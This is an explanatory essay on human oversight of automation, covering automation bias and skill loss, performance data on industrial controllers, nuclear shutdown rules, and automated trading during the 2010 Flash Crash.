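The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation without drawbacks. Each increase seemed to bring some further loss after a breakdown, including the increase to the medium degree that designers had often recommended as a safe compromise. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US Air Force, similarly concludes that intermediate automation leaves people with better awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough for them to take over well. The review adds that firms often automate a task so that staff can do something else at the same time, which draws their attention away from the machine they are supposed to watch.

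### Following a machine that is wrong

In the nine experiments behind the recovery figure, the automation broke down completely, so participants had a chance to notice that it had stopped. A machine that keeps working but gives wrong advice is harder to deal with. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this problem as automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of checking.

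In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that announced the events. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Airline pilots made both kinds of error in a separate simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

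*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report that Skitka prepared for NASA, points out that the aviation industry had adopted such aids largely to reduce human error. The experiments show that the aids also cause errors. The experiments weaken the case for treating a person as an independent check on a machine, because many of the students stopped looking for the aid's mistakes even though they had everything they needed to catch them. They don't show that people do worse with an aid overall, because the researchers concentrated on the few events that the aid got wrong.

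### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that much of this applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, made no difference in two and made it worse in one. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, has a figure for performance after a breakdown, and it shows no effect.

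Their list leaves out a relevant result from one of the four, an experiment with airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder. The pilots did better with a more automated aid when it was right and worse when it failed. The meta-analysis cites this as evidence for the lumberjack effect but doesn't count it towards the recovery figure. So there was some evidence of a trade-off among professionals, but very little evidence about professionals overall.

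Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant as its control room would show it. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

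The crews dealt with the valve about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload didn't change. Their measured awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The difference was fairly large. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning on four of these studies, reports that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the experiment didn't explain.

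Two of the other studies support the same conclusion. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness or on how participants handled failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers, and they worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in only when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

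Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews was not a proper test, mainly because the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working throughout. A proper test would have switched the procedure system off without warning or made it suggest a wrong step. A working system that helps operators manage faults may well make them better at it.

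They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important different readings were in the current situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which someone taking over needs to know. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains in normal running with losses after a failure. It had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the procedures were more automated, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

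The objection about the valve is the most serious, but it only narrows the finding. Dealing with broken equipment is a large part of an operator's job, and these crews did it no worse with more automation. Because small samples usually hide effects, the small number of crews is a good reason to distrust the results that showed no difference, but a weaker reason to distrust the rise in awareness. The main doubt about that rise is what the questions measured. Neither side has shown how licensed crews cope when the automation itself breaks down, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces.

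### What counts as a failure

The dispute was partly about how to define automation failure, and Jamieson and Skraaning returned to that question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers have defined it either too narrowly or too broadly, without giving good reasons. The narrow definition leaves out events that have endangered real aircraft, and they describe three of these. Their own classification includes cases where the automation works as intended but outside its design range, where it enters a mode the crew doesn't expect, and where someone switches it off by accident. It also includes automation that hides a broken component by compensating for it, as the tank's controller did with the slow leak.

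Others accept the need for a classification but disagree about its form. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, say that this classification sorts failures by their visible symptoms, which is useful for designing training scenarios. They propose a complementary scheme that draws on an older distinction between acting from practised skill, following a rule and reasoning from knowledge. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the boundaries of the system expand, and prefers to keep several definitions.

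Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from experiments in which the automation breaks down completely, because a complete breakdown is easy to arrange in a laboratory and easy to score. When automation compensates for a fault without alerting the operator, the operator doesn't get the clear signal that a breakdown gives, and may start the takeover much later than any participant in these studies.

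### From the laboratory to the control room

In the Idaho study, the same people ran the same plant with different amounts of automation, so the automation very likely caused the differences. The size of those differences is much less likely to carry over to a real control room. Students learn a task in a few hours, while licensed operators train for years and work in crews whose members can check one another. Even a little practice made a large difference in Idaho, where the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Part of the loss found in experiments with beginners may therefore come from inexperience, and real crews may do better.

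Other features of the laboratory probably make the loss look smaller than it is. The Idaho participants met a fault about every ten minutes and knew that more were coming. An operator at a reliable plant may go months without one, so boredom and misplaced trust have much longer to build up. Participants in a simulator are also in no danger and don't have to decide whether to shut down a plant that is earning money.

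Awareness is also hard to measure fairly. When Le Blanc and colleagues paused the simulation and asked which readings were out of range, participants scored slightly worse in manual mode than in the other modes. The lower scores may only mean that the question was harder in manual mode, because manual control left more readings out of range. With the automation running, the right answer was usually "none", so a participant who had not been paying attention could still get it right.

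Even the degree of automation is less clear in a real plant than in an experiment. In another study in their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, using records of every controller, interlock and automatic program that had been active. Depending on how they combined the records, they could justify almost any ranking. According to a US aviation report that they quote, several airlines first gave pilots fixed levels of automation to choose from, then dropped the levels because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale.

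The evidence on driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Losing skills and failing to learn them

An experiment that lasts a few hours or days can't test Bainbridge's claim that manual skill decays over years of watching a machine. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

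The researchers compared only examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the AI caused the whole difference, the doctors became noticeably worse at working without it within a few months.

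The study was observational, so it cannot show that the AI was the cause. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also cannot distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for the machine to point something out, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without the machine. Because the comparison left out examinations with AI, it doesn't show whether patients as a whole were better or worse off.

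A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about a related problem, whether people acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete programming tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

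Random assignment makes it likely that access to the assistant caused the lower scores. But the trial covered a single session, and the developers might have caught up with further use of the library. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score well, while those who had it write their code tended to score badly. The researchers didn't assign people to these ways of working, so the more motivated developers may have asked more questions. The result is still relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, because finding errors is a large part of supervising automated work.

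Her remedy also has some experimental support. The National Academies cite studies in which people who regularly switched back to manual work stayed more engaged during those periods and kept their skills better. They also warn that switching at a bad moment can cause trouble, and that people may be too busy to switch when they most need to.

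## Operating data from process plants

Process plants log measurements, alarms and operators' actions around the clock. Most of these logs cover ordinary weeks, without experiments or serious problems.

### The standard controller

Most industrial controllers share one design, known as PID after its three terms. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, put its share at 97% of 11,600 controllers across 18 sites. If e is the target minus the current reading, the controller sets its output u, such as the opening of a valve, to

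u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

- The proportional term, P·e, reacts to the present error.
- The integral term, I·∫e dt, adds up past errors and keeps changing the output until the error is gone.
- The derivative term, D·de/dt, reacts to how fast the error is changing and damps swings.

Engineers tune a controller by choosing its proportional, integral and derivative gains. In the tank with the slow leak, the integral term would open the supply valve a little further each hour.

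A reading can vary even under a good controller, because no feedback controller can cancel a disturbance before the delay in the process has passed. Thomas Harris proposed a way to allow for this in a 1989 paper. Engineers use the plant's logs to estimate how much the reading would vary under the best possible feedback controller, and compare that with how much it actually varies. If a tank's level has a typical error of four centimetres and the best controller would leave two, the level varies twice as much as it has to. Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2014), in *Celebrating 25 years of control loop performance monitoring*, credit Harris's paper with starting the field.

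Some readings should vary, though. Many tanks serve as buffers, whose level rises and falls to keep the outflow smooth. Desborough and Miller therefore gave lower ratings to level controllers that passed too much variation on to the outflow.

### How well installed controllers perform

Around 2000, Desborough and Miller reported on 26,000 PID controllers from many industries and countries. An algorithm graded each one by combining a benchmark like Harris's with a measure of oscillation, adjusted for what the controller regulated, such as flow, pressure or level.

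| Grade | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

"Open loop" means the controller was in manual mode, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the record. Either way, the measurement no longer affects the valve, so there is no feedback. Some of these controllers were rightly idle, such as one on a bypass pipe that a plant uses only during startup. But among the controllers that were not open loop, only half performed acceptably or better.

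The survey also covered only PID controllers. Many plants have a second layer of automation, called model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the PID controllers' targets. Desborough and Miller estimated that as many as 30% of these systems were switched off. In a similar number, operators had narrowed the limits so much that the system could hardly change anything.

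The number of controllers a plant has bought is therefore a poor guide to how automated it is. A manager who looked only at the design drawings would think feedback was correcting every one of these measurements.

### Why operators switch to manual

According to a 2020 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), operators quickly lose patience with controllers that work badly, so a controller left in manual is a useful sign of a fault. Horch (2005), in *Control loops*, notes that many badly tuned controllers can make production worse. An operator who switches such a controller to manual is probably right to do so.

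The fault often lies outside the controller. Desborough and Miller describe a case in which a team checking for gas leaks tightened the seals around leaking valves. The valves then began to stick, and weeks later operators complained that the readings were oscillating. No choice of P, I and D settings can fix a sticking valve, so a technician had to loosen the seals again.

Poor communication can have the same effect. In a scenario that Desborough and Miller call typical, a night operator changes a controller's gain to maximize output while the cooling water is cold. The day operator, who is trying to save energy and doesn't know about the change, gets one alarm after another. He or she then switches the controller to manual and spends the rest of the shift making corrections by hand, which takes attention away from other work.

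The manual switch gives operators some control, because they can stop a bad controller from disturbing the rest of the plant even if they can't repair it or explain what is wrong. But it also makes the fault easier to tolerate, and the plant may leave it unrepaired for months. Desborough and Miller estimated that about 10,000 control engineers looked after three million controllers, or 300 each, and many plants had no control engineer of their own.

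Neglected basic controllers can also disable the automation above them. In 1998, a temperature in one unit at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland began to oscillate. As a result, the predictive controller was often at its limits, and a program that maximised the feed could not run safely. Engineers found four badly tuned PID controllers and retuned them. They also updated a few of the predictive controller's models and changed some temperature limits. The unit's throughput rose once the program was running again.

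### Newer surveys

More recent data look better. In *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights into control loop*, Nash (2020) pooled records from 116 plants. About 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their intended mode, and another 5% were occasionally outside it. About 20% needed retuning. Nash compares these figures with a 1993 article by David Ender, who reported that more than 30% of controllers were in manual and 65% were poorly tuned.

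Plants have probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Nash calls Ender's figures anecdotal. Nash's count leaves out controllers stuck at a limit, which Desborough and Miller included. It also comes from customers of Nash's company, which sells software for monitoring controllers. Plants that buy such software probably look after their controllers better than most. Desborough and Miller worked for Honeywell, another supplier, which had a commercial reason to stress how badly unmonitored controllers perform.

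Large firms now automate much of this monitoring too. Shah (2019) reports that the chemical company BASF monitors more than 30,000 controllers this way at its main site in Ludwigshafen, and Saudi Aramco about 15,000 across several sites. An engineer responsible for hundreds of controllers can then start with those performing worst.

These surveys compare controllers with an ideal controller, not with the workers they replaced, so they don't measure how much automation reduced variability. The closest evidence is a British government report from 2001, cited by Nash, which estimated that plants that don't use their controllers properly lose 2–5% of throughput and use 5–15% more energy. It named controllers in manual mode as a main cause. These ranges are too broad to apply to any single plant, but they suggest that working controllers usually do better than operators with many other tasks.

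### Automatic shutdown and the 30-minute rule

Operators can switch off an ordinary controller whenever they like, but they have much less freedom with the systems that protect a nuclear reactor. A rapid shutdown, known as a trip or scram, inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, so it needs cooling even after the shutdown.

Some faults develop too fast for a person to diagnose, so reactors shut down automatically. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Safety shouldn't depend on operators' actions during that time. If operators would then need ten minutes to carry out an action, the automatic systems must be able to keep the plant safe without them for at least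 40 minutes.

The 30-minute figure is a design rule, and ONR states that it isn't based on an analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already paying attention to the load and only has to stop the crane.

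Western European regulators also set a 30-minute limit, but they count from the start of the fault, while ONR counts from when the control room receives a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives, as examples of suitable minimum times, 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out methods for calculating and validating the time that each action needs.

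Under ONR's guidance, operators should be able to start a safety system before it starts itself and to repair one that has failed, but not to turn off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. They can still stop the reactor, but they lose much of their ability to turn off its protection. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) reports that designers have tended to restrict operators in this way since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

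*Item B-17*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shows how much more reliable regulators expected automatic protection to be than human operators. In 1982 the NRC assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 under high stress and once in 1,000 when they have more time. It called the uncertainties in these assumptions very large. The NRC eventually closed the issue without requiring more automation, because its staff judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

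### How often reactors trip

*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) reports 46 unplanned trips in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. Some trips may be counted in more than one category, so the true numbers may be slightly lower. *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (Nuclear News, 2026) lists 95 operating reactors, which works out to about one trip per reactor every two years.

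Reactor trips have become less frequent over the long run. At pressurised-water reactors, the more common type in America, Johnson and Ma found a clear fall between 2013 and 2022 in the largest category of trips, those that did not affect the heat-removal systems. The 2016 edition of the same study had found a similar fall for boiling-water reactors. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, from the trade site NukeWorker, shows total trips peaking at 69 in 2013. Fewer trips suggest that plants are holding their targets better, but maintenance, training and management changed over these years along with automation. The NRC also rates plants partly on their unplanned trips, which gives managers another reason to prevent them.

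Operators still shut reactors down themselves. They started 315, or about 40%, of the 779 trips that NukeWorker lists from 2011 onward. In recent years a reactor has taken about 11 days on average to return to full power, so a crew's decision to shut down loses the plant a lot of income.

Automation itself causes some trips. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) attributes 19 unexpected trips between 2016 and 2023, about 5.6% of the total, to failures of digital equipment. The share of safety reports that involved digital equipment rose from about 1% to over 5% in the same period. Plants were also installing more of it, so the rise doesn't show that it became less reliable.

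### Safeguards that share a part

Process plants use several safeguards in a row to protect against rare accidents. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even when the main control system and the other safeguards have failed. If the layers are independent, engineers can estimate the risk that all of them fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

Suppose a dangerous upset, such as a rapid rise in pressure, occurs once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. A separate automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is then

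1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

or one accident in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the alarm and the trip both rely on one pressure sensor, which fails to show the upset one time in fifty. The earlier figures of one in ten and one in a hundred now cover everything except the sensor. When the sensor fails, both layers fail. When it works, both fail together one time in a thousand, as before. The rate becomes

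1/10 × (1/50 + 49/50 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0021 per year

This is one accident in about 480 years, some 20 times worse. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Arrangement | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| One shared sensor | 480 years |
| One shared sensor, and a trip that is ten times as reliable | 500 years |
| A separate sensor for each layer | 2,800 years |
| Separate sensors, with a tenth of sensor failures affecting both | 1,900 years |

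A better trip would reduce the risk by almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensor. Adding a second sensor helps far more, but it loses some of its value if both can fail for the same reason, such as one technician calibrating them wrongly. The main controller should also have its own sensor, because a stuck reading from a shared one can cause the upset and keep the alarm from sounding. The IAEA's rules for analysing accidents reflect this concern, since analysts may not assume that the ordinary control system will help.

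Shared failures are common enough to matter. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 97 digital failures at US nuclear plants. In 18 of them, a single cause disabled or may have disabled several components. The operator's failure rate also varies. Desborough and Miller point out that plants have too many alarms because alarms are so easy to add. They add that an incident can set off so many at once that the operator can't find the cause, as happened before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. If the operator never responds correctly, the original plant with fully independent layers has an accident every 1,000 years.

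Lackman and Söderlund describe a 2006 failure at the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden that affected both the automation and the operators. A short circuit outside the plant sent a surge through its electrical systems. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but the surge had disabled several backup power units, and two of the four emergency diesel generators could not start automatically. The surge also cut off the signals that showed operators the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes, the operators connected the two generators by hand. Investigators concluded that the core would probably have melted if all four generator systems had failed and nobody had acted within eight hours. The operators were an effective last layer of protection because they could still connect the generators without the automation.

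### Failures and skills that the logs miss

Operating data provide little evidence about very rare failures. If a safeguard works every time in N demands, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in N. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply about 340 unexpected US trips in eight years. Even if the shutdown systems had worked every time, that record alone would show only that their failure rate was below about one in 110. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. Regular tests add evidence, but they may miss a cause that disables several safeguards at once. Liu and colleagues add that the records for digital equipment often don't include how many devices were in use, how long they ran or why they failed.

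The logs are also a poor guide to what operators contribute. Experienced staff told many stories of someone preventing an incident at an early stage, but Lackman and Söderlund found such cases very hard to document because plants don't normally report them. Incident reports therefore overstate how often people cause trouble compared with how often they prevent it.

Loss of skill is even harder to see in the logs. A log records that an operator left a controller in automatic for a year, but not whether the operator could have run the process by hand. The fall in manual operation that Nash reports is good for holding the target, but it also gives operators less of the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed. A plant's figures could improve every year while its crew became less able to take over, and nobody could tell this from the logs until the crew had to take over.

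## Market data from before and after trading was automated

Thousands of people and firms send orders to a market for their own reasons, and the price is whatever the latest buyer and seller agreed on. A market has no operator and no target price, so controlling it means keeping trading orderly, so that people can buy or sell at any moment close to the last price and prices jump only when there is news.

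Different parties hold the other abilities. A trading firm controls its own program if it knows which orders the program has sent and can stop it. An exchange can halt trading in one security or all securities, and can cancel trades made at absurd prices. A process plant has no equivalent to cancelling trades, because nobody can undo a spill.

### Trading costs on ordinary days

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $45.88 and the best offer to sell is $45.92. Someone who buys the share and immediately sells it loses the difference, called the spread. A narrow spread means trading is cheap.

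Until 2003, clerks for dealers known as specialists typed in these two prices by hand for each stock on the New York Stock Exchange. They typed all day and could barely keep up. Then the exchange introduced software, called autoquote, that published a new price whenever the orders changed. The exchange started with six stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on 27 May.

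*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) used this staggered introduction of autoquote as a natural experiment. Spreads were already falling and algorithmic trading was already growing, so comparing the years before and after would not have shown whether one caused the other. But between January and May, some stocks had autoquote and others did not yet. News that moved the whole market affected both groups, so any difference that appeared when a stock switched was probably caused by the switch. The sample covered 1,082 stocks over eight months.

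The researchers couldn't see which orders came from programs, so as a proxy they counted electronic messages, such as new orders and cancellations, relative to the value of shares traded. Message traffic rose by about half in the most active stocks after the switch. They then estimated how spreads responded to the part of the increase that autoquote had caused.

For the largest fifth of companies, the gap between the midpoint price and the price traders paid narrowed by about 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The average gap was 3.67 basis points, so trading became about 5% cheaper. A fund buying 30,000 shares at $45.90 would save about $23, a small amount that becomes large across a whole market. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect for smaller companies, perhaps because most of them switched on the same day, which left few stocks to compare them with.

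The saving came mainly from correcting old prices faster. When good news arrives, a dealer who is still offering to sell at yesterday's price loses money to anyone who reacts first, and dealers widen their spreads to cover this. A program can withdraw the offer sooner. A short delay helps the controller of a water tank in the same way. Dealers and other suppliers of quotes also kept part of the gain, since their revenue per trade rose. The researchers suggested that competition between them was weak at first because few firms had good algorithms.

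Autoquote automated the publishing of prices, but specialists still made most trades by hand. The study is therefore good evidence about one step of automation but provides little evidence about a market run entirely by programs. Later evidence on ordinary days is also mostly favourable. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) linked very fast trading to more orders on display and lower short-term volatility.

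More speed doesn't always improve a market, though. The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which heavy rain disrupts. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) compared trading in dry and wet weather. When rain took away the fastest firms' advantage, trading became cheaper and prices less volatile. A program that lets a dealer withdraw an old quote makes the market work better, but giving a few firms a further fraction of a second mostly helps them trade against quotes that slower firms have not yet withdrawn.

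### Extreme moves in one stock and in many

Specialists had formal duties to keep trading orderly. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, often have no such duties and may stop trading whenever they like, so their usefulness in a crisis depends on whether they keep trading.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when the price of one stock moved sharply, fast traders on average took the other side of the trades pushing it, which dampened the move. When several stocks moved sharply at once, fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied, meaning that they mostly accepted other people's standing offers instead of making their own. The paper found little evidence that fast traders caused extreme moves.

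An example suggests why the number of stocks matters. Suppose a firm holds equal positions in 25 stocks. If their prices move independently, the typical combined loss is only five times the typical loss on one stock, because gains and losses partly cancel. If all 25 fall together, the combined loss is 25 times the loss on one. The firm then reaches its risk limit much sooner, and other firms with similar limits reach theirs at about the same time. A single cause can therefore make most of a market's fast traders withdraw, just as one failed sensor can disable several plant safeguards that share it.

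The time scale may matter too. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 stocks and found that fast traders significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds. This contradicts Brogaard and colleagues, who used ten-second intervals. Both results could be true if programs sell in the first second and buy in the next few. But Desagre and colleagues called fast traders' behaviour in such crashes ambiguous, because the result depended on how they measured it.

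### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented crash of an automated market began in E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. E-minis rise and fall with the index and trade entirely electronically in Chicago. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that autumn.

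Prices were already falling and unusually volatile that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

This is a feedback loop that measures trading volume. Over the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded per minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours. But volume had surged, and it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. The program was keeping to its target. Its designers had used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, but volume was a poor guide to that on that afternoon.

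Part of the volume came from fast traders passing contracts among themselves. They bought some of what the program sold, reached the limit of what they were willing to hold, and sold again, often to one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading brought in hardly any new buyers, but it counted as volume, so it allowed the program to sell faster.

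*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records that identify the account behind every trade. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and labels 16 very active ones high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while long-term buyers bought a net total of about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the regulators' joint report. The fast traders and market makers could hold less than a fifth of the 30,000-contract difference.

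Much of the rest went to firms that bought futures while selling the underlying shares, and their selling spread the fall in prices from Chicago to the stock market in New York. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1% of the number that morning.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when the next trades would set off a chain of stop orders and move the price more than six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level. During a pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

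Individual stocks had no such pause, and many kept falling after the futures had turned. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, while staff checked whether the data were real. With few genuine offers left, some orders traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that dealers post far from the market and never expect to use. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 and at one cent at 2:49. A minute later it was back at $39.51.

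Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades and let the others stand. An investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price therefore kept the loss, while one who had sold at 65% below got the shares back. Cancellations can also hurt a firm that helps by buying. If the firm buys shares at a very low price and resells them at a normal one, but the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes shares it no longer has. Firms that fear this have a reason to stay out when buyers are most needed.

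### The dispute over the cause

The joint report presented the fund's sell program as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the orders were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. But the fall took minutes, and the program's share of volume during those minutes, close to 9%, is more relevant. CME Group's claim that the orders were legitimate hedging is more convincing. The fund broke no rule, and a sale of this size might have passed without trouble on a calmer day.

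The role of fast traders is harder to settle. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. They were more cautious in the final version. From second to second, fast traders normally bought when the price was rising and sold when it was falling. This pattern didn't change significantly during the fall, although the pattern of the slower market makers did. Shortly before the pause, fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further. With so few buyers left, these sales very likely pushed the price down, but the data can't show by how much, because price changes also cause firms to sell.

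If the final version is right, the fast traders' programs behaved on 6 May much as they did on any other day. An inspector who tested each program separately might have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the combination of a seller that ignored price, buyers with small limits and a shrinking supply of other orders, which fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

Five years later, US authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much this contributed to the crash is still disputed. The regulators' report had not mentioned Sarao. They had a record of every trade but missed his possible role, partly because cancelled orders do not result in trades.

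### Circuit breakers and price bands

Regulators responded by extending automatic halts. American stock markets now have two main kinds.

Price bands apply to single stocks. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. With a band around $39.98, nobody could have sold Accenture for less than about $37.98.

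The band moves with the average price, so it limits how fast a price falls more than how far. In a steady fall, the average over the last five minutes roughly equals the price two and a half minutes ago. A stock losing 1% a minute therefore stays only about 2.5% below its average and never reaches the band, although it loses 10% in ten minutes. Trading stops only if the price falls faster than roughly 2% a minute.

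Market-wide circuit breakers limit the size of a fall. If the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. A drop of 13% stops it again, and at 20% the market closes for the day. Exchanges first adopted such rules after the crash of October 1987.

A halt gives slower participants time to respond. Programs can withdraw from a market in milliseconds, but a pension fund that would buy at the lower price may need several minutes to notice and decide. The five-second halt in futures trading in 2010 was too short for most people to do this, so the buyers who ended the fall were probably other programs and traders who already had orders ready.

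The standard objection to trading halts is that they can cause the fall they are meant to stop. People who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell before it, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a model in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as the market nears the threshold. In the model, volatility rises near the threshold and the market becomes more likely to reach it.

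China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening and the second a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators dropped the rules that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, and nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without the rules.

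Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange sped up as they approached the daily limit, clearly for rises and only weakly for falls. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to an auction of about five minutes. The difference makes sense if traders mainly fear being locked in, since a seller had to wait minutes in Spain but possibly until the next day in Taiwan.

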